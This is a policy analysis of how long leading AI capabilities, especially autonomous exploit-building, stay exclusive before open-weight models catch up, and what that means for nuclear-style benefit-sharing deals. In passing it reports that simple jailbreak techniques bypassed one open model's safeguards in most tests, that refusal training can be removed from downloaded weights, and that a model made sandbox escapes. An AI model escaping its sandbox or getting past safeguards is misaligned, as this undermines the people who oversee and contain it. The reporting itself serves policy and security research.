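# How long AI capability can be withheld, and what that means for benefit-sharing agreements

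## What does it mean for AI's benefits to be separable from its dangers for a limited time?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member renounces such weapons. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the members that have the technology to help them with equipment, materials and know-how. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects their civil programmes to check that nobody diverts material to bombs. Scholars dispute how much the treaty ever depended on this exchange of technology for restraint, but several proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow it.

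*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the IAEA as an agency that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and works against the spread of weapons, but has no power to punish anyone. When its inspectors found Iran in violation of the treaty, the agency reported the case to the UN Security Council, and sanctions followed. Iran eventually accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for the lifting of those sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which it could do because the relief it had given Iran was revocable.

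Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, closely follows the nuclear model. An International AI Agency would have a mandate to spread access to AI and to monitor safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement would back the agency by allowing only states that meet its standards to import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield finds the analogy appealing partly because the AI supply chain is narrow. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

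Arrangements of this kind are benefit-sharing bargains, in which a technology's leaders give other states some of its benefits (the inducement) in return for restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three kinds of benefit that AI leaders could share. These are the means of building AI, such as computing power and expertise, the use of finished systems, and money. A state that receives computing power and training can build its own systems, including dangerous ones. Money gives a state no new AI capability, and the state may feel short-changed if it wanted a say in how the technology develops.

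### Separability

Separability is the degree to which a supplier can share a technology's beneficial uses without also sharing its dangerous ones. Nuclear technology is partly separable. A supplier can sell a country reactor fuel, which is too dilute to explode, and keep the plant that enriched the uranium at home. The separation is imperfect, since an enrichment plant built for reactor fuel can later make weapons material, but much of what a country wants from nuclear technology comes in forms that are far from usable in a bomb.

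The same AI skill is often both useful and dangerous. For example, some software mistakes let intruders in, and a person must find such a flaw before either repairing or exploiting it. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe a dispute over GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can find these flaws. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers need advanced defensive tools as much as the large firms to which American developers had given them. Critics replied that the company's protections against misuse become harder to enforce once anyone can download the model and alter it.

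A supplier that cannot provide an AI model's beneficial capabilities without its dangerous ones can still choose who uses the model and under what supervision. How well this works depends on where the model is physically located.

### Where a model sits and who controls it

Developers train an AI model by having a computer repeatedly adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well on examples and practice tasks. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them. Once training ends, the weights are a file that someone can copy like any other. Running the finished model is called inference, and each use takes computing time. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports that one very long run, a simulated attack on a company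 network, cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights private. Customers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, but they never receive the weights. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. This benefits users, who can, as AISI notes, keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular job, and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, as Z.ai did to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. But the developer loses every control that depended on having the only copy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still offers some protection, though people with the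 weights can often reverse it easily. Unlike lifting sanctions on Iran, which the United States could reverse, releasing the weights is permanent, because copies keep circulating whatever the developer later decides.

An open model can still be hard to run. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the hardware minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes and calls the hurdle brutal. It stops a teenager with a laptop but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

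### A capability restricted in April and downloadable in August

Time-limited separability depends on withholding the newest capability, so it lasts only until others can obtain that capability anyway. The clearest case so far began on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, the safety document released with a new model, that it had decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could, without human help, build sophisticated, end-to-end cyber exploits, which are working methods for turning software flaws into break-ins.

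Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company says they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The model's benefits were separate from its dangers for a while only because Anthropic restricted who could use it, not because of anything in the model itself.

The list mattered for less than five months. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held the weights back for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. On 28 August, according to Cornelißen, the weights appeared on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models for download. A month later Fasano and colleagues wrote that Glasswing had been meant to give defenders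 a head start on attackers with similarly capable models, and that such models "have now arrived".

"Similarly capable" needs qualifying, because Anthropic sells a closed product that competes with Z.ai's free one, and its comparison covers only building exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Both findings can hold if GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that had alarmed Anthropic in April, building whole exploits unaided, but remained weaker than Mythos Preview overall. The threshold probably matters more to defenders than the overall gap.

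The pattern extends beyond hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's previous model across a range of subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall capabilities in June 2026 level with those of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI had released in December 2025.

### Pointless to withhold, or safe to share

A government or company that has been withholding a capability might consider sharing it for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

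Withholding may have become pointless because the people it was meant to keep out can get something as good elsewhere. The holder then gives up the benefits of sharing while preventing little harm. Alternatively, the expected harm from wider use may have fallen to a tolerable level, either because defenders have fixed the weaknesses the capability would have exposed or because reliable safeguards now keep users from the dangerous part.

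Sharing a capability is not necessarily safe just because withholding it has become pointless. If copies of a building's master key are on sale in the street, the caretaker gains nothing by guarding his own, but the locks are no harder to open. Whether withholding is pointless depends on who else can supply the capability, while the safety of sharing depends on the defenses against its misuse.

AISI treats the interval before open models catch up as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare, but that time can run out before they finish. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written at the end of October, two months after GLM-5.3 became downloadable, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that had earned the month the name "Black October". Emergency responders were under strain, and Lambert expected the rise in discovered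 flaws to take a long time to level off. This does not show that GLM-5.3 caused the wave. Defenders also produce disclosures when they use such tools well, and Lambert reads the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working. Still, the wave is hard to reconcile with the idea that defences had caught up by the time the capability was freely available.

A developer may also judge a model safe enough to share before withholding it becomes pointless. In its April statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Anthropic said that it eventually wanted users to have models of this class, once it had developed safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It opened one to the public in June with some safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. GLM-5.3 was still two months away,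 so it had not yet made withholding pointless. Anthropic shared the model because it judged the protections good enough.

Those protections run on the server, however, so a downloaded model doesn't include them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A developer can therefore be right that its own version is safe to share, even while an equivalent model without those protections is available elsewhere.

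### A level that spreads and a frontier that moves

Discussions of AI capability "spreading" can also confuse a fixed level of capability with the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Once a model reaches a fixed level, such as the ability to build a working exploit unaided, more people can obtain that capability over time. Outsiders can compare only models that someone beyond the developer has used, so the frontier they measure excludes any model a company keeps entirely to itself. Mythos Preview counted from April because Glasswing's members had access to it.

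Suppose the best open-weight models trail the frontier by a constant lag, say six months. Each new capability then becomes downloadable six months after it first appears, so none can be withheld for longer than that. But as long as the frontier keeps rising, the leaders always have some capability that is not yet downloadable. Over a ten-year agreement, they would lose exclusive access to twenty successive six-month bands of capability and still be ahead on the last day. Real lags vary, and nothing guarantees that an open model will follow at all.

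The capability that was exceptional in April 2026 had spread by November, but by then newer models had surpassed it. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Anthropic already had a newer model, Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's figures for ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and described it as better still at discovering vulnerabilities.

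However, a single number for "level" leaves out large differences in specific capabilities. GLM-5.3 tied with another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on a general index of useful work, but scored 54.4% on ExploitBench to Kimi K3's 32.2%. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws more than exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored slightly ahead of the best closed models. A negotiator who wanted to write a capability level into an agreement would have to specify which capability and how to test for it.

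How widely a fixed level of AI capability has spread determines what a state could get without signing a benefit-sharing agreement, and therefore what a capability handed over at signing is worth some years later. One obstacle to benefit sharing that Clare and colleagues list is that it may prove redundant if markets and free downloads deliver the benefits anyway. How far the frontier has moved determines what the leaders still have to offer later, and which new dangers the promised restraint would need to cover.

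Time matters here because institutions are slow to establish. Belfield notes that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to set up, and expects one for AI to take similarly long. Belfield's design uses access to chips as the inducement. The value of that access depends on Belfield's explicit assumption that building the most capable models will keep requiring enormous computing power, beyond the reach of almost any company in the world. Belfield concedes that significant improvements in algorithms would make the whole scheme much less compelling.

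## Why does a fixed level of AI capability keep getting cheaper?

The cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a model of how AI capabilities get cheaper and spread. The model is based partly on earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on what happens when AI systems need less data.

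### How hardware and algorithms combine

The model follows a developer's money through two steps. The developer first spends i dollars on computing and gets b, a number of arithmetic operations to use for training:

b = f_h(i)

Here f_h is the price performance of the hardware, or how many operations a dollar buys. Algorithms then turn those operations into performance p, such as accuracy on a test:

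p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Pilz and colleagues shorten this to p = f_c(i) and call f_c compute efficiency.

Both steps improve with time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that better image-recognition algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. These are yearly improvements of about 1.4 and 2.5 times. Together they cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year, close to the fall of about 3.8-fold a year implied by the ImageNet prices.

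Suppose a developer has to spend i dollars this year to reach some level of performance. Next year f_c is higher, so spending i dollars again would produce a better model. This gain is the performance effect. Since performance also rises with spending, the developer could instead spend less and still reach the original level. This fall in the investment needed for a fixed level of performance is the access effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the curve shifts to the left and upwards. The access effect is the horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one, and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

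### Why leaders can stay ahead while capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet afford to train a model with some capability X. After a first round of efficiency improvements, the large investor can afford it. After a second round, the company can too, and after a third, so can the individual. But by then the large investor has benefited from all three rounds and can train models with capabilities well beyond X.

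Efficiency improvements increase the amount of computing a dollar buys by the same factor for everyone. A developer with $100 million can therefore always do 100 times as much computing as a developer with $1 million. The smaller developer eventually reaches every level of capability, but always after the same delay.

How fast costs fall determines the length of that delay. If the cost of a capability falls k-fold a year, one that costs $100 million today will cost $100 million divided by k^t after t years. It comes within a $1 million budget when k^t = 100, which takes ln(100)/ln(k) years.

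| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $10 million is enough | Years until $1 million is enough | Years until $100,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

These delays are much longer than the one between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came close to matching it at building exploits less than five months later. Even if costs fall tenfold a year, they fall only by a factor of 2.6 in five months, so a developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's resources couldn't have caught up that fast through the access effect alone. Either Z.ai's resources were much closer to Anthropic's than that, or it had a shortcut, such as training on another model's outputs. The people who downloaded GLM-5.3 needed no training budget. The basic model leaves out downloading because it assumes that developers have only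 the models they train themselves.

The model has exceptions in both directions. Leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so developers now gain almost nothing from a bigger budget, while smaller developers can still catch up. Performance can also reach a practical ceiling. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only a few commands doesn't get more useful when its software learns rare words.

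In winner-takes-all markets, a leader can stay dominant after losing its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues cite Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it harder for customers to leave. They add that where people compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, even a slightly better model can be very valuable.

Leading developers have also spent more on training. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If costs fall threefold a year, a developer with a fixed $1 million would have to wait 1.4 years to match GPT-3 and 4.2 years to match GPT-4. The delay grows as leaders spend more, even though each capability keeps getting cheaper.

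Developers also don't all get the same improvements. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4. Even a published idea may help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. In his made-up example, the design multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 for a small run and by 4 for a run 100,000 times larger.

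### How fast training costs fall for language models

The 3.6-fold figure comes from image recognition, and language models may differ. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure progress in language models directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy standard tests. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

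The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. If hardware improved at its earlier pace, the combined gain would be about 2.7-fold a year, and the cost of a $100 million capability would fall to $1 million in 4.7 years.

That rate may be wrong for large models, because Patel and Han's biggest training runs used about a millionth of the computing that went into GPT-4. They think better text may matter less for larger models, which would make their estimate too high. But they also think the main value of new recipes was to make huge training runs possible, which small experiments can't show. They tested only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in later stages.

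Budgets are also hard to compare, because published figures often cover only the final training run. The widely quoted figure for the Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

### The price of running a model

A state that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it but still pays for computing every time someone uses it.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast the cost of running AI models has fallen. The researchers used archived web pages to collect the lowest prices that any provider charged between April 2024 and November 2025. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. To calculate the cost of completing a benchmark, the researchers multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. They did this for GPQA Diamond, a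 set of graduate-level science questions, and for benchmarks in competition mathematics and software repair.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell roughly 5 to 10 times a year. The science benchmark had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. The software benchmark had only 21 prices, so its estimate is much less certain. When they included every model in their data, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two.

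Some of this fall comes from companies accepting less profit rather than from better technology. To exclude that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company with the right machines can offer these, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the computing. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a reduction of about threefold a year to better algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data and distillation (training one model on a stronger model's outputs).

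High scores got cheaper much faster than low ones. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the top band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. This matters for benefit sharing because leaders are most likely to withhold the newest capabilities.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and produced more text while reasoning through a problem. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. A customer could therefore get last year's level of capability for a fifth or a tenth of last year's price, but had to pay at least three times as much as last year to use the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the apparent progress came from this extra spending. With the cost of the test held constant, scores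 on the science questions rose only about half as fast.

Later estimates vary widely. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A shorter version, Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), explains that the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. By their comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell only a quarter as fast.

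The price in their main example fell faster than average. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that at a 725-fold fall, or at least 80-fold a year. A negotiator who planned around that example would badly overestimate how quickly most capabilities get cheaper.

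Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in a larger dataset of more than 21,000 price observations from 86 providers. Zhu estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

Roodman and Zhu probably disagree partly because they track different models. Roodman follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. A state that wants one capability can choose the cheapest supplier, so Roodman's measure is closer to what it would pay. But any such estimate depends on benchmarks, and developers sometimes train models on text that contains the test questions, which inflates the scores. Removing the suspect benchmarks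 changed Zhu's estimate of the yearly rate by two-thirds.

### A faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data suggesting that the frontier had begun to move faster. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token, averaged over the test text.

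*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, compares the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In its straight-line fits, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

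The data don't show whether training became more efficient or OpenAI spent more on it. Raschka would like to see the same graph with the amount of computing on the horizontal axis instead of the date, which would help settle this. LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the sudden improvement was partly OpenAI catching up on delayed progress, and the new pace may not last.

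The earlier figures fit that explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Almost any improvement would look fast compared with that. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. There may also be a measurement problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

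Loss also doesn't fully measure capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Scores like these combine many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because most individual tests become too easy within a few years. Two combined measures, one from Epoch AI and one from METR itself, show no acceleration comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss.

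METR's analysis therefore can't provide a new value of k for the cost calculation. It describes what one leading company achieved with budgets and methods that it mostly keeps private. If OpenAI has found more efficient ways to train, it benefits from the performance effect immediately. Other developers get the access effect only once they learn or rediscover those methods, so OpenAI's lead could lengthen at first.

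### Why free weights are costly to run

A model's weights take up a lot of memory. The 217-gigabyte minimum for GLM-5.3 leaves only a little over two bits per parameter. That requires heavy compression, which usually makes a model less accurate. A more common format uses eight bits, or one byte, per parameter, so a model with two trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 25 of them just to hold the weights.

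The mixture-of-experts design reduces only part of this cost. Each token takes less arithmetic because most of the sub-networks sit idle, but the next token may need different ones, so the operator normally keeps all of them in fast memory. The operator also has to direct each token to the right sub-networks, spread the work evenly between chips and move data among them. Gundlach and colleagues note that these tasks make such models inefficient on a small scale. They also found that mixture-of-experts models were the most economical open-weight choice for harder work, so a small-scale user can't always avoid the problem by choosing a simpler design.

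A company that serves thousands of customers from the same machines can divide the cost among them, while a single user pays for chips that are idle most of the day. This is why many people rent access to open-weight models from hosting companies. In November 2025, rented open-weight models offered most of the best deals on GPQA Diamond at low and medium prices, although closed models had the highest scores. But renters lose some of the benefits of a downloadable model, since their data leaves their own machines and the host can cut them off.

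Closed models are getting cheaper too. Tabarrok argues that this makes open models less of a threat to the leading companies than they seem, because those companies can offer older levels of performance at rapidly falling prices. A government that wants a capability for ordinary public services may therefore find it cheaper to buy from a closed developer than to run a free model itself. But if it wants a system that no foreign supplier can switch off, it has to pay for its own chips and electricity, and those costs rise with each additional user.

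## How far behind the frontier are freely downloadable models?

A state that plans to download an AI model with a given capability, rather than train one, has to wait until a developer releases good enough weights. This lag is the time between when a capability level first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. Estimates for 2026 range from under two months to about eight months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test.

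### Looking back from a release

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became downloadable on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, became downloadable on 1 December with a score of 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier, on 9 June. A state unwilling to depend on a Chinese model would therefore be about three months further behind, the time between 9 June and 1 September.

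Several earlier flagship models also came out two to six months behind. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

Another way to measure the gap is to compare scores on a single day. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. A government can use the time gap to estimate how long a fixed level of capability is likely to stay exclusive, and the score gap to see how much better the leaders' current models are. If closed models started improving twice as fast and the time gap stayed at four months, the score gap would double.

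### Estimates for general capability

Epoch AI averages the lag over days rather than releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart.

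The "not significantly better" standard is generous to open models. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would rise to six months.

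Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at about 4.4 months from different data. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) that the model completes half the time. In Mozilla's September fit to METR's data, the horizon of the best closed models was 1.74 times that of the best open ones, and it doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models need to improve by that factor:

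5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. In the same fit, open models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both rates held. A similar extrapolation has already failed. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a blog post from June, extended a trend line through past lags on one index, which reached zero around 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Doubleword had warned that a single benchmark might not give the whole picture.

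Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and time how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. That time roughly halved from one era to the next. Open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the second era in 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the third.

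But three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on which model marks the start of each. Epoch AI's averages moved slightly the other way. Its earlier estimate was a lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025.

### Estimates for hacking

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The short tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need ten years' experience. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old, but AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

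Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 counts back from October rather than from the model's release in August, which makes the gap look wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the model's score on Epoch's cyber index as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. GLM-5.3 therefore matched closed models released about four to five months before it.

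By Raschka's method, GLM-5.3 was 127 days behind GPT-5.5 on the day its weights came out. Counting the restricted Mythos Preview raises the lag to 143 days. Both figures are within AISI's range of four to seven months. The closed models had meanwhile kept improving, and the best scored 171 by October.

### How the choice of test changes the lag

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model roughly matched closed models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own tests, some of them unpublished, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit a conclusion.

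The difference seems to come partly from whether the tests are public. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can prepare for a public test by building practice tasks that closely resemble it and training on those, as Cloutier and colleagues describe. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, which would make its four-month estimate too short. Selective reporting may also explain some of the difference, since companies have reason to publish the tests on which their models do well.

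Two other analyses calculate lags from published indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), looks back from every record-setting open model up to June 2026, using Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), compares Kimi K3's position on that index with a preliminary estimate of its score on Epoch's index. The table compares their results with the others for three models.

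| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks (CAISI) | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General tests, some unpublished (CAISI) | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 |
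| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (AISI) | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 |

The Intelligence Index gives some of the shortest lags. According to scaling01, 58% of its weight goes to short coding problems and to tasks in which the model works as an agent. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that the index is somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier. The newsletter also predicts that open models will stay close in coding, because developers can train on public code and check the answers automatically.

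Downloadable models lag further in other skills. When Kimi K3 came out, it led a ranking in which developers vote on web pages without knowing which model built them, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious result, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

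Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. A government that judged open models by their coding would overestimate how well they do many other office jobs.

### The lag between releases

A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and about 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro arrived about 100 days later, although another open model, such as GLM-5.3, may have narrowed the gap in the meantime.

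K3.1 Pro made a range of capability levels downloadable at once. The highest had been exclusive to closed models for 64 days, and the lowest may have been exclusive for as long as 195 days. Raschka's release-day figure measures only the highest level, so it understates how long most of these capabilities were exclusive. Epoch's daily average includes the lag's growth between releases, so it is a better guide to the typical lag.

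Past gaps also can't show how long today's exclusive capabilities will last. In July, scaling01 tried to forecast this by extrapolating from the past progress of Moonshot and Z.ai. In the central estimates, each company matches Mythos Preview a little under nine months after the model's April announcement. The range across the two companies is roughly six and a half to twelve and a half months.

Open models may have matched Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 are about equally capable, and the open model K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement. But the forecast used a different index, and open models tend to do better on some indexes than on others.

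### Models that outsiders can't test

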